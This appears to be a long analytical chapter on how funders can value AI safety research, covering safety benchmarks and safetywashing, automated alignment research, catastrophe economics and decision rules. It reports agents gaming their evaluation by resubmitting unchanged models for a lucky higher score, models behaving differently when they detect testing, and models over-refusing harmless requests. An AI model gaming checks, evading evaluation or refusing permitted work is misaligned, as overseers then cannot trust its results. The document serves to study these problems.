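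In Gan's model, whether slower AI research is safer depends on how productive safety research is. A delay leaves people exposed for longer at each stage, but it also gives safety researchers longer to learn. At the rate of learning he assumes, the second effect is more than five times as large as the first. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as he assumes, the delay would add to the danger.

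## Whether a contribution to safety can be measured

Gan had to assume how productive safety research is because nobody has measured it, and funders have the same problem. They can count saved working hours from timesheets, but every other criterion requires an estimate of how much the spending improves safety.

### From money to lower risk

A grant lowers the risk of catastrophe in four steps. The money pays for papers and tools, AI developers adopt some of them, their models then fail less often, and a catastrophe becomes less likely. Data exist for every step except the last:

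| Step | Data that exist | What the data leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Money to papers and tools | Grant records, publications, software | Whether the work is useful |
| Papers and tools to adoption | Developers' reports on their models | Methods that developers use but don't disclose |
| Adoption to fewer failures | Tests of a model before and after a change | Failures that nobody has thought to test for |
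| Fewer failures to a lower risk of catastrophe | None, because no such catastrophe has happened | Almost everything |

Suppose a grant has a 30 per cent chance of producing a method that works, and developers would use it on 40 per cent of the most capable models. On those models, the method would halve one kind of failure, which accounts for 5 per cent of the risk of catastrophe. Multiplying the four figures gives a 0.3 per cent cut in the risk. If the risk is 1 in 100, the grant lowers it by 3 in 100,000.

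Experience with earlier grants could improve the first three figures. The 5 per cent is a judgement, and informed people might put it anywhere from 0.5 to 50 per cent, a range that alone changes the estimated value of the grant a hundredfold.

Making a model safer can even increase harm if it leads a developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back. In the earlier release example, a developer that would pay only $4 billion of a $20 billion loss profits from releasing any model with less than a one-in-three chance of being dangerous. If safety research lowers that chance from 40 to 30 per cent, the developer releases the model, and society loses $4.6 billion on average. A funder therefore has to ask how a safety result will change developers' decisions as well as their models.

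### Counting the time gained

Additionality is the difference between what happens with the spending and what would have happened without it. Other researchers would usually find the same useful method eventually, so a funder can often measure additionality by how much sooner the spending produced it.

Suppose a method halves a yearly risk of 0.2 per cent, and a grant makes it available six months sooner:

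*0.1 percentage points a year × half a year = 0.05 percentage points*

A funder who took credit for ten years of lower risk would claim a reduction of one percentage point, which is 20 times the grant's actual effect. If another funder would have paid for the same work at the same time, the grant makes no difference.

The estimate depends on when others would have found the method, which nobody can observe but which can sometimes be inferred roughly. If three teams are already working on the problem, the grant probably saves little time. If the problem tends to shrink as developers build more capable models, the grant may save little time even when nobody else is working on it.

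The timing of the gain matters too. If the danger begins in 2035, developing a method in 2029 instead of 2030 does not directly prevent a catastrophe, but it may let other researchers build on the method sooner.

### When safety work makes products better

Some safety work also makes AI systems more powerful or more useful, which is called a capability spillover. The standard example is training from human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answers they prefer. The developer then trains the first model to give answers that the second one rates highly.

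Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017 to get AI systems to do what people want. The method also made language models much better products. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same method.

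When safety research also makes AI products more useful, a productivity criterion counts that as a benefit, but a risk criterion may count it as a harm. Suppose researchers find a training method that cuts a yearly risk of 0.2 per cent by a tenth, and they find it one year before anyone else would have. Their work reduces the risk by 0.02 percentage points for that year. The method also makes chatbots more useful, which adds $100 million to output and attracts investment. As a result, a more dangerous generation of AI arrives three months early.

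If that generation carries a total risk of 2 per cent, and each month of safety research beforehand would have cut that risk by a hundredth, the lost months add about 0.06 percentage points of risk. A funder who counts output sees a gain of $100 million, while one who counts risk sees a net increase of 0.04 percentage points and would reject the project.

One commenter on the forum post *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* believes that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. That is possible, but the harm also has to be measured against what would have happened without the research. If product teams would have discovered training from human feedback six months later anyway, safety researchers brought its commercial effects forward by only six months.

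Spillovers can also help a method to spread. Developers have a strong reason to adopt a method that improves their products, and may ignore one that makes them slower or less useful. A method with no spillover that removes 20 per cent of a risk, but that developers use on only one model in ten, reduces the overall risk less than a method that removes 5 per cent and reaches every model. The funder has to weigh wider adoption against any faster progress that the spillover causes.

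Gan finds that a regulator loses little by fixing the share of computing power for safety research before knowing how well the research works, unless the research also advances capabilities. He notes that safety research is hard to distinguish from capabilities research, even for someone who can see how a laboratory uses its computers.

### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A test score can improve because a model is safer or because it is more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked how often common safety tests fail to separate the two. The title is their word for presenting an improvement in capabilities as progress on safety.

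They collected the scores of 26 chatbot models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense. They combined these into one score for each model, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, which was about 71 per cent. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety test.

A correlation of 100 per cent means that the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe. For comparison, tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another.

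| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoids social stereotypes | −37% |
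| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests they examined mostly tracked general ability. Their tests included QuALITY because researchers use it in experiments on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

A high correlation suggests that developers will improve the property anyway as they build more capable models, so a grant to improve it may gain little time, even if the property is important. The negative correlations point to problems that may get worse without special effort.

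The correlations are across different models, so they don't show whether a safety method works. A researcher can still apply the method to one model and measure the change. Ren and colleagues doubt this approach would last, because once a score becomes popular, developers are tempted to raise it just by building a more capable model.

The Brier score is commonly used to measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but it can also improve just because the model is right more often. It averages the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the result, so lower is better. A model that gives 70 per cent confidence and is right 70 per cent of the time scores 0.21. One that gives 95 per cent confidence and is right 95 per cent of the time scores about 0.05. Confidence matches accuracy exactly in both cases, so the second model scores better only because it is more accurate.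 When Ren and colleagues used a measure that removes this effect, the correlation with accuracy fell from 95.5 to 20.1 per cent.

### Disagreement between safety tests

Later work supports the distinction between what models know and how they behave. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models choose dangerous actions and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safe choices and general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models in the study, was also among the most likely to choose a dangerous action.

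The newer studies also show that safety tests often disagree with one another. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 tests, 39 of them about safety. Tests that shared a safety label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often ranked the models quite differently. Two tests were more likely to agree if they used the same scoring method than if they covered the same subject.

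A test labelled as measuring bias may also measure reasoning ability. In one question from BBQ, a widely used bias test, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ agreed more closely with results on reasoning tests than with results on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report for recent commercial releases.

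Developers have widely adopted this bias test, which a funder would normally count as a success. But a model's score may improve because it reasons better, even if it is no less biased. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between bias tests doesn't prove that any of them is bad, because "bias" may cover several distinct problems.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compared eight safety tests across 134 models. The tests seem to measure three separate things, since a single underlying score explained 47 per cent of the differences between models, while three scores explained 77 per cent. One of the three, strictness in refusing requests, was almost unrelated to performance on TruthfulQA, so a grant for work that makes models refuse more may not make them more truthful.

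A headline score can also reward a model that makes no judgement. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a test that asks models to decide whether records of AI agents at work are unsafe. About 53 per cent of the records are unsafe, and a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the test's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

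Wang and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. On R-Judge, it recognised only 4 per cent of harmless records as harmless, the worst result of the 18. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at harm as safe, so a model can score well because it is incompetent. The same model might be dangerous if it were more capable.

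Tests of the same narrow behaviour can still support each other. After allowing for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with scores on a separate test of whether models help with harmful requests. Because only 19 models were compared, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.97. A funder can reasonably treat the two tests as evidence about that behaviour, though neither would justify a claim about safety in general.

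### Fixing chosen failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether research reduces failures. The researchers asked AI agents to find training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception, flattery, invented claims and leaks of private information. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, where two of the three researchers are based.

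Five agents worked on each problem at once, for up to 48 hours. An agent chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result. A monitoring program then checked the code, and the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. Finally, a separate program measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

*gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)*

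If training raised a score from 60 to 70 out of 100, it closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. Each problem had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise a combined score that fell to zero if the result on even one test did not improve. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

For all ten problems, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then tested selected methods further. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and the methods reduced nearly all the problems in longer conversations that another AI system had designed to provoke bad behaviour. However, in two runs on flattery, the agents closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap.

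Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because they could learn from about 150 scored attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

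In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on a safety audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to choose its training data, so the result is weaker evidence than a result on an unseen test would be.

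These experiments give good evidence that the methods reduce the chosen failures, at least soon after training. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks. They would also have missed most capability spillovers, because they checked for losses of ability but not gains.

Estimating how much reducing these failures would lower catastrophic risk is much harder. If the ten problems caused half of the risk, and closing a quarter of the gap removed a quarter of that half, the risk would fall by an eighth. But if most of the risk comes from problems that nobody has a test for, the same progress would barely reduce it. Chen and colleagues name unknown and rare failures as one of the main dangers of relying on automated research.

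Rare failures are hard to find even with a good test. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000. To show that it fails less than once in a million, the tester would need about 3 million trials without a failure. Even then, the model might behave differently when it can tell that it isn't being tested.

The study's results also matter for deciding which grants to make. Each agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so running five for 48 hours costs about $960, not counting the chips used for training. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours. If anyone can search for training methods this cheaply, a grant for another method against a well-known failure may save only days. A grant for a reliable test of a failure that nobody can yet measure may save much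 more time, because the automated search can't begin without a test.

### The estimates funders use

Some funders estimate the value of research time instead of the value of results. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, commissioned models that compare ways to bring more people into the field. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers a prize, a workshop and a social event. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers a fellowship, a course, a university group and research stipends.

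Both posts count benefits in "quality-adjusted research years", so a more productive researcher's work counts for more. In the discussion of the student-programme post, a scientist is assumed to count ten times as much as a doctoral student, partly because scientists' papers receive far more citations. One reader asked where to find the tenfold weight, because the published settings appeared to give everyone the same ability.

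The ranking of two programmes can depend on how much weight a scientist gets relative to a doctoral student. Suppose one programme produces one scientist and another produces five doctoral students at the same cost. The first programme is twice as good as the second if a scientist counts as ten students, but only a fifth as good if they count equally. The method can help a funder choose between training programmes, but it measures only the first step between funding and reduced risk, so it can't show whether the extra research makes anyone safer.

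*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a forum post, tries to cover every step. It estimates how many years of life the whole field might save and divides them by the number of researchers:

| Input | Low estimate | Median estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life at stake | 83 billion | 500 billion | 6 |
| Chance that research works × fall in risk if it does | 1% × 1% | 50% × 5% | 250 |
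| Researchers who share the credit | 10,000 | 2,500 | 4 |
| Years of life saved per researcher | 830 | 5 million | 6,000 |

The results differ by a factor of 6,000, mostly because of different assumptions about the effect of the research. The calculation also doesn't include the initial risk, so a 5 per cent fall has to mean 5 percentage points. If it meant 5 per cent of a 10 per cent risk, the fall would be 0.5 percentage points and the median result would be a tenth as large.

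Dividing the total effect by the number of researchers gives an average, which is probably higher than the effect of hiring one more, as a commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* points out. Suppose 500 researchers have a 3 per cent chance of preventing a disaster and 1,000 have a 4 per cent chance. The average across all 1,000 is 4 in 100,000 each, but the second 500 add only 2 in 100,000 each.

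*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* avoids that mistake by assuming that each doubling of total research cuts the risk by the same percentage. It also assumes that a new researcher adds only 30 per cent of their apparent contribution, because someone else might otherwise have done the job. Its author, a first-year university student, concludes that one new researcher does as much good as giving about $5.1 million a year to highly effective global health charities.

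The student assumed that each doubling cuts the risk by 5 per cent, because a forum commenter had suggested 5 to 10 per cent, and says that nobody has measured the figure. Like Jones, the student left out the chance of doing harm, and another commenter objected to this. If each doubling had a 90 per cent chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and a 10 per cent chance of raising it by a tenth, the expected cut would be 8 per cent.

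The starting risk matters just as much. The student used 0.75 per cent and attributed it to a group of forecasters, one of whom later pointed out that the group had estimated 25 per cent. Correcting this alone would make the result about 33 times larger. The student left the article unchanged, warned that other numbers were probably wrong too, and now endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

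Expert surveys do not settle how large the risk is to begin with. In one forecasting tournament, forecasters with strong track records put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while specialists put it at 3 per cent. Even if everyone surveyed agreed on the size of the risk, a funder would still need to know how much of it a project removes.

For now, these calculations are most useful for showing which assumption a funder should investigate first. In both forum posts, the assumption about the research's effect has the least evidence. Trials like those of Chen and colleagues can improve estimates of how well a method works on known failures, but they can't show how much of the total risk comes from those failures.

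### What funders ask for and what they reward

Funders' selection rules address parts of this problem. Coefficient Giving, a large American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, looks for causes that are important, neglected and tractable. Neglect is a rough guide to additionality. A grant is less likely to duplicate other people's work in a field with little money, but a field may also be neglected because nobody has found anything useful to do in it.

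The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks its evaluators how valuable each extra dollar would be to each applicant, then uses software to combine their answers. An evaluator might rate an applicant's first $100,000 highly and the next $100,000 much lower. This method directly addresses the difference between average and marginal effects, but the ratings are still judgements.

The private investment available through AISI's Alignment Project could help a method reach developers, but it also favours work with commercial spillovers. A funder that cares mainly about risk should ask whether that work also speeds up the development of dangerous systems.

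Applicants will adapt to whatever a funder rewards. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers already have a reason to describe capabilities work as safety research to win grants. They recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety test also report how closely its scores track general ability, and a funder could make this reporting a condition of payment.

Rewarding any single indicator would make the problem worse. A laboratory paid for each paper can split one result into three papers. A laboratory judged by the share of computing power it gives to safety can relabel other research as safety work. OpenAI made a commitment of this kind in 2023, when it promised alignment 20 per cent of the computing power it had then secured. If funders reward refusals of harmful requests, developers can produce models that also refuse harmless ones. Desai and colleagues found that models with better refusal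 scores tended to be worse at answering harmless requests.

Chen and colleagues' monitors caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, even though the agents had rules against it. In 26 of those cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. When agents trained against only one test, their methods did not work reliably on others.

A funder can borrow some of that study's protections. It can use several different tests and combine the scores so that success on one can't hide failure on another. If a method closes 60 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average is 40 per cent, but the combined score that Chen and colleagues used is zero. The funder can also keep one test hidden until the work is finished, and budget for replacing it when repeated use makes it unreliable.

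## Choosing when the risk figures are guesses

Better tests can improve some of a funder's estimates, but the funder has to choose long before anyone knows how large the total risk is. One option is to average the guesses, as most of the earlier calculations do. However, economists who study climate change and other catastrophes have found that the average can depend almost entirely on the least reliable guess.

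### When the worst cases swamp the average

Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that this happens when nobody can say how bad the worst outcome would be. He was writing about global warming but included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of other dangers that might be as bad.

His argument concerns the tail of a probability distribution, the part that covers rare and extreme outcomes. In a thin tail, the chance of an outcome shrinks very fast as the outcome gets more extreme. In a fat tail it shrinks more slowly, so extreme outcomes are rare but not negligible.

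Not knowing how a system behaves makes the tail fatter, which means extreme losses are more likely. Suppose the losses from a new technology follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 2. A loss of more than 6 is then more than three standard deviations above the average, and Conte and Kelly (2021) put the chance of such an event at 0.13 per cent. Now suppose the standard deviation is equally likely to be 1 or 3. It still averages 2, but the chance of a loss above 6 rises to about 1.1 per cent, nearly all of it from the case where the standard deviation is 3. The chance of a loss above 12 rises about 16,000-fold.

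If the standard deviation could be arbitrarily large, the tail becomes fat in the strict sense. Weitzman shows that no finite amount of data removes this fat tail, because disasters are too rare to provide enough observations.

He then compares how fast the probability falls with how fast the harm grows. Suppose each step up in severity makes a disaster ten times less likely. If each step multiplies the harm by five, successive steps add 10, 5, 2.5 and so on to the expected harm, and the total never exceeds 20. If each step multiplies the harm by twenty, they add 10, 20, 40 and so on, and the total grows without limit. Weitzman's model resembles the second case, because losing a given amount hurts far more when people have little left.

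He called the result the "dismal theorem". If nothing limits the harm, people in the model would give up an unlimited amount today for one more guaranteed unit of consumption in the future. Weitzman does not take the infinity literally. He limits the harm by putting a value on survival, similar to the value of a statistical life but for a whole civilisation. If *h*, the rate at which extra consumption loses value, is 2, his equations give:

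*share of consumption to give up = (risk × value of survival) ÷ (1 + risk × value of survival)*

The value of survival is a multiple of each person's consumption. For a 0.5 per cent risk, the results are:

| Value of survival, as a multiple of consumption | Share of consumption worth giving up to remove the risk |
|---|---|
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

Weitzman gives a rough multiple of 100 for an individual life and thinks the right multiple for a civilisation is probably much higher. Even an analyst who knew the risk was exactly 0.5 per cent would not know whether to recommend giving up a third of consumption or nearly all of it.

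Weitzman concludes that analysts should not treat a probability as zero just because it is small and imprecise, but he admits he cannot say how much extra caution is right. He also asks how to compare the fat tail of climate change with the fat tails of proposed remedies, such as deliberately cooling the planet. A funder of AI safety faces the same problem if a project could backfire.

### Nordhaus's reply

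The climate economist William Nordhaus argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He gave a fuller account in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

One condition of the theorem is that harm has no limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If the harm is unlimited, they should pay even if the chance of a collision is one in a hundred billion billion. He considers that conclusion unrealistic. This is a good objection to the theorem, but it is weaker against Weitzman's own calculations, which limit the harm.

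Fat tails are also not enough by themselves. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the outcome depends on *h* and on a number *k*, which is lower when very large losses are more common:

*the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is finite if h < 1 + k*

To estimate *k*, Nordhaus looked at falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. With *k* at about 3, the theorem would apply only if *h* were at least 4, which he thinks is higher than economists normally observe.

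There are two reasons to doubt that conclusion. For falls of more than 70 per cent, Nordhaus's own estimate of *k* is about 2.4, so an *h* of 3.4 would be enough, which is within the range of 2 to 5 that economists often use. His data also come from countries that survived, often with trade or aid from others, so they are weak evidence about a disaster that leaves nobody to help.

Nordhaus's most useful point for a funder is that the theorem involves no choice between policies. If no affordable project could stop the largest asteroids, the damage they would do doesn't affect which project to choose. Similarly, if a test catches ordinary faults in AI systems but could not prevent a catastrophe, the size of that catastrophe adds nothing to the test's value.

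He also suggests checking whether a policy changes as rarer disasters are included. For example, planners might first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and ban building within 100 metres of a fault. They then repeat the analysis with rarer and rarer earthquakes. If the distance soon stops changing, they can ignore the rest of the tail. If it keeps growing to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, the policy depends on the tail. A funder can compare grants in the same way, adding rarer disasters each time to see whether the preferred grant changes.

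Weitzman responded in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) and later said he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the technical details (Weitzman 2011). Nordhaus found in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies. Nordhaus has the better case on infinite losses, but Weitzman is right that capping the harm does not make the answer reliable, because the answer then depends on the cap.

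The loss from human extinction has a limit if the funder counts only people now alive. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. With the loss fixed at that figure, the least reliable remaining estimate is how much a project lowers the risk.

### Asking how large the benefit must be

Break-even analysis avoids estimating that number. The funder instead works out how large the reduction in risk would have to be to justify the cost:

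*break-even reduction = cost ÷ (number of people × value of a life)*

With the $10 million value that Jones uses, spending $10 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 1 in 340,000:

*$10 billion ÷ (340 million × $10 million) = 1 in 340,000*

| Spending | Reduction in extinction risk that justifies it |
|---|---|
| $10 million, about CAISI's 2026 budget | 1 in 340 million |
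| $100 million | 1 in 34 million |
| $10 billion | 1 in 340,000 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 34,000 |

These thresholds rely on applying the value of a statistical life, which is estimated from small risks to individuals, to a disaster that kills everyone. Shulman and Thornley got a threshold of about 1 in 65,000 for $10 billion by making stricter assumptions. They used a lower value of life, discounted it, and assumed that some people would survive.

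The calculation shows that a low chance of success is not enough reason to reject the $10 billion programme. An opponent would have to argue that the programme would lower the risk by less than 1 in 340,000, or that the money would do more good elsewhere.

The threshold of 1 in 340,000 does not show whether the programme would achieve that reduction in risk. No experiment can distinguish a reduction of that size from one ten times smaller, even though the threshold sounds easy to meet. A programme that achieved nothing would also look very close to the threshold.

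Expressing the threshold as a share of the total risk can help. If the total is 1 in 100, spending the $10 billion has to remove only about 1 part in 3,400 of it. If the total is 1 in 10,000, it has to remove about 3 per cent. If the total is less than 1 in 340,000, even removing all of it would not justify the cost. People who know the field may find it easier to judge whether a programme could remove 3 per cent of a risk than whether it could lower extinction risk by 1 in 340,000.

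Breaking even is also a low standard. Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers give $4 for each $1 spent as a low estimate of the return on ordinary research. To match that, the programme would have to lower the risk by about 1 in 85,000.

### Several catastrophes and one budget

Even if programmes against AI, pandemics and nuclear war each pass the break-even test, it may be wrong to fund all three, as *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) showed.

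In the simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless people prevent them. Each would halve consumption at that date. Preventing either one costs 35 per cent of consumption, both today and at that date. People would be willing to give up 40 per cent to prevent one of them, so each project seems worthwhile by itself.

The table starts from a consumption of 100 and sets *h* at 2. Welfare is negative in this formula, so a figure closer to zero is better.

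| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 25 | −5.00 |
| One | 65 | 32.5 | −4.62 |
| Both | 42.25 | 42.25 | −4.73 |

The best choice is to prevent one catastrophe and accept the other. Paying for the first project leaves people with so much less to spend that another 35 per cent cut would hurt more than before. They would now give up at most 33 per cent to prevent the other catastrophe, which is less than the 35 per cent it would cost.

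Martin and Pindyck summarise their general result as "benefits add, costs multiply". If people are already going to prevent one catastrophe, they should prevent another only if:

*benefit of the other ÷ cost of the other > 1 + benefit of the one already chosen*

Benefits and costs here are both proportional changes in welfare. In the example, the benefit is 0.67 and the cost is 0.54, a ratio of 1.24. The second project would need a ratio above 1.67.

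Choosing the best project first and then the next best can also go wrong. Martin and Pindyck describe three catastrophes. Preventing the first is worth half of consumption and costs a third of it. Preventing either of the others is worth three-eighths and costs a fifth. If people could prevent only one, they should choose the first, but the best plan is to prevent only the other two.

They also tried the method on seven catastrophes, including a very deadly virus, nuclear terrorism and a climate disaster, but not AI. They describe some of their inputs as speculative. With *h* at 2, people should prevent all but earthquakes and the climate disaster. With *h* at 4, people should prevent the climate disaster but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. The result changes because a higher *h* gives more weight to severe losses. In their figures, a climate disaster is ten times less likely than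 a bioterrorist attack in any year, but would cut consumption by about 20 per cent instead of 3 per cent.

This matters for proposals as large as the 15.8 per cent of GDP in Jones's baseline, since spending that much would make every other precaution harder to afford. It matters much less for a single grant. Martin and Pindyck confirm that the ordinary rule holds when projects are few and very small compared with the economy. A $100 million grant is about 0.0003 per cent of American GDP, so a funder can compare grants of that size by their benefit-cost ratios. Two grants against the same danger may still overlap, as in Shulman and Thornley's example of the engineered disease.

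### Three invented projects

Suppose a funder has $100 million and three proposals that each cost that much. The inputs below are all made up, including the reductions in extinction risk.

| Project | Extra output | Reduction in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| A: shared test suite | $60 million a year for five years | 1 in 100 million |
| B: alignment research | $10 million a year for five years | 1 in 10 million |
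| C: verification centre | None | 2 in a million if states reach an agreement, which has a 10 per cent chance |

At a discount rate of 3 per cent, A's output is worth $275 million today and B's $46 million. Counting 340 million American lives at $10 million each, without discounting, A's reduction in risk is worth $34 million and B's $340 million. C's reduction would be worth $6.8 billion with an agreement, or $680 million after allowing for the 10 per cent chance of one.

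| Benefits counted | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 2.7 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Harm averted only | 0.34 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| Both | 3.1 | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| Both, with every risk reduction ten times smaller | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

A funder who counts only output would choose A and reject the other two. One who counts only harm averted would choose C and reject A. A funder who counts both would find all three worthwhile and rank C first. If the risk reductions are ten times smaller, the ranking reverses and only A is worth its cost.

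A's ratio barely changes because nearly all its value comes from saved working hours, which the funder can check. B and C depend on guesses about risk, and A overtakes C if every risk reduction is less than about 43 per cent of its stated size. Informed people can disagree a hundredfold about such figures, so C's large lead in the third row is not a strong reason to choose it.

A discount rate of 7 per cent would not change the order in any row. The order depends more on whose lives the funder counts. If the funder valued the lives of all 8 billion or so people in the world at $10 million each, the benefits from lower risk would be about 24 times larger, and C would come first even in the last row.

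### What the other criteria add

Under the public-good criterion, the funder asks who would pay for each project without a grant. If the largest firm captures 5 per cent of A's savings, it gains about $14 million, so it will not spend $100 million to build the test suite alone. A firm would need to capture more than 36 per cent of the savings to justify paying for A by itself.

A still has the best prospect of private funding. Eight firms that each captured 5 per cent would together gain $110 million, so they could share the cost and still profit. If they were likely to do that, a grant for A would add little, even though its ratio is reliable. B's output is worth less than it costs to produce, even if one firm captures all of it, and C has no output to sell.

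Judging A by the decisions it improves shows that its estimated return depends on two assumptions. The first is that developers act on the test results, which is how A affects risk. If they ignored the results, the combined ratio would fall only from 3.1 to 2.7, since firms would still save time. The second is that the test suites stay useful, but they become less useful over time. If A's yearly savings halved each year after the first, its output would be worth $110 million instead of $275 million, and the combined ratio would drop to about 1.4.

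For C, the most important number is the chance of an agreement. The 10 per cent must be the amount by which the centre raises that chance, as in the earlier formula for the value of verification. If 10 per cent were instead the total chance with the centre, and the states had a 6 per cent chance of making and keeping the same agreement without it, C would add only 4 percentage points. Its ratio would fall from 6.8 to 2.7, below both A and B.

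B's weak point is that alignment research may speed up AI development. If the research's commercial spillovers led to dangerous systems sooner and raised the risk by 1 in 10 million, they would cancel the whole safety benefit, leaving only the output, with a ratio of 0.46.

### Choosing by the largest regret

A funder who distrusts the probabilities can use a rule that needs fewer of them, such as *minimax regret*, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. The funder first lists the cases that might be true. An option's regret in each case is how far it falls short of the best option in that case. The funder then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

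The table applies the rule to the three projects, with net benefits in millions of dollars after subtracting the $100 million cost.

| Project | Stated risk reductions are right | Reductions are ten times smaller | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 209 | 178 | 371 |
| B | 286 | −20 | 294 |
| C | 580 | −32 | 210 |

If the stated figures are right, choosing A yields $371 million less than choosing C. If the reductions are ten times smaller, choosing C yields $210 million less than choosing A. C therefore has the smallest maximum regret. A more cautious funder might instead compare each project's worst result and choose A, which leaves a surplus of at least $178 million in either case.

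Gan used minimax regret to reach the result described earlier, that a regulator usually loses little by fixing safety's share of computing power in advance. He compared each fixed share with the share the regulator would have chosen after learning how well safety research works. The loss can be larger when safety work also advances capabilities, because that changes which shares are feasible.

The rule still depends on judgement, because someone has to decide which cases to include. Suppose the funder adds a case in which spies steal secrets from C's verification centre and the theft raises extinction risk by 1 in 10 million, while A and B perform as stated. C would then lose $440 million and have a maximum regret of $726 million. The funder would choose B, although B comes second in both of the original cases.

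Minimax regret also ignores how likely each case is. The table values C using the 10 per cent chance of an agreement. If the funder distrusts that figure too, "agreement" and "no agreement" become separate cases. Missing an agreement by choosing A or B could cost more than $6 billion, while choosing C and getting no agreement would cost at most $386 million. The funder would therefore choose C even if the chance of an agreement were one in a million. It is a mistake to discard evidence about a probability, and people often have some evidence about whether governments are willing to negotiate.

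Splitting the money can reduce regret. If each project's benefits grew in proportion to its funding, giving about 36 per cent of the budget to A and 64 per cent to C would cut the maximum regret in the original table to about $134 million. That assumption is reasonable for a test suite, which can be scaled down to cover fewer subjects, but less so for the verification centre, because rival states may not trust one that is only two-thirds built.

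The funder could also pay to improve the guesses before choosing. Suppose the stated risk reductions and the ten-times-smaller ones are equally likely. C then has the highest expected surplus, at $274 million. If the funder could learn which figures were right before choosing, the expected surplus would rise to $379 million, so the information would be worth up to $105 million, slightly more than the cost of a project.

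A cheaper study could test the assumption that matters most to C, though no study could settle the whole question. On the stated figures, C beats B only if the centre raises the chance of an agreement by more than about 5.7 percentage points. Before paying for a building, the funder could ask officials in the relevant governments what they would sign if they could check on their rivals, and what they would sign even if they couldn't.
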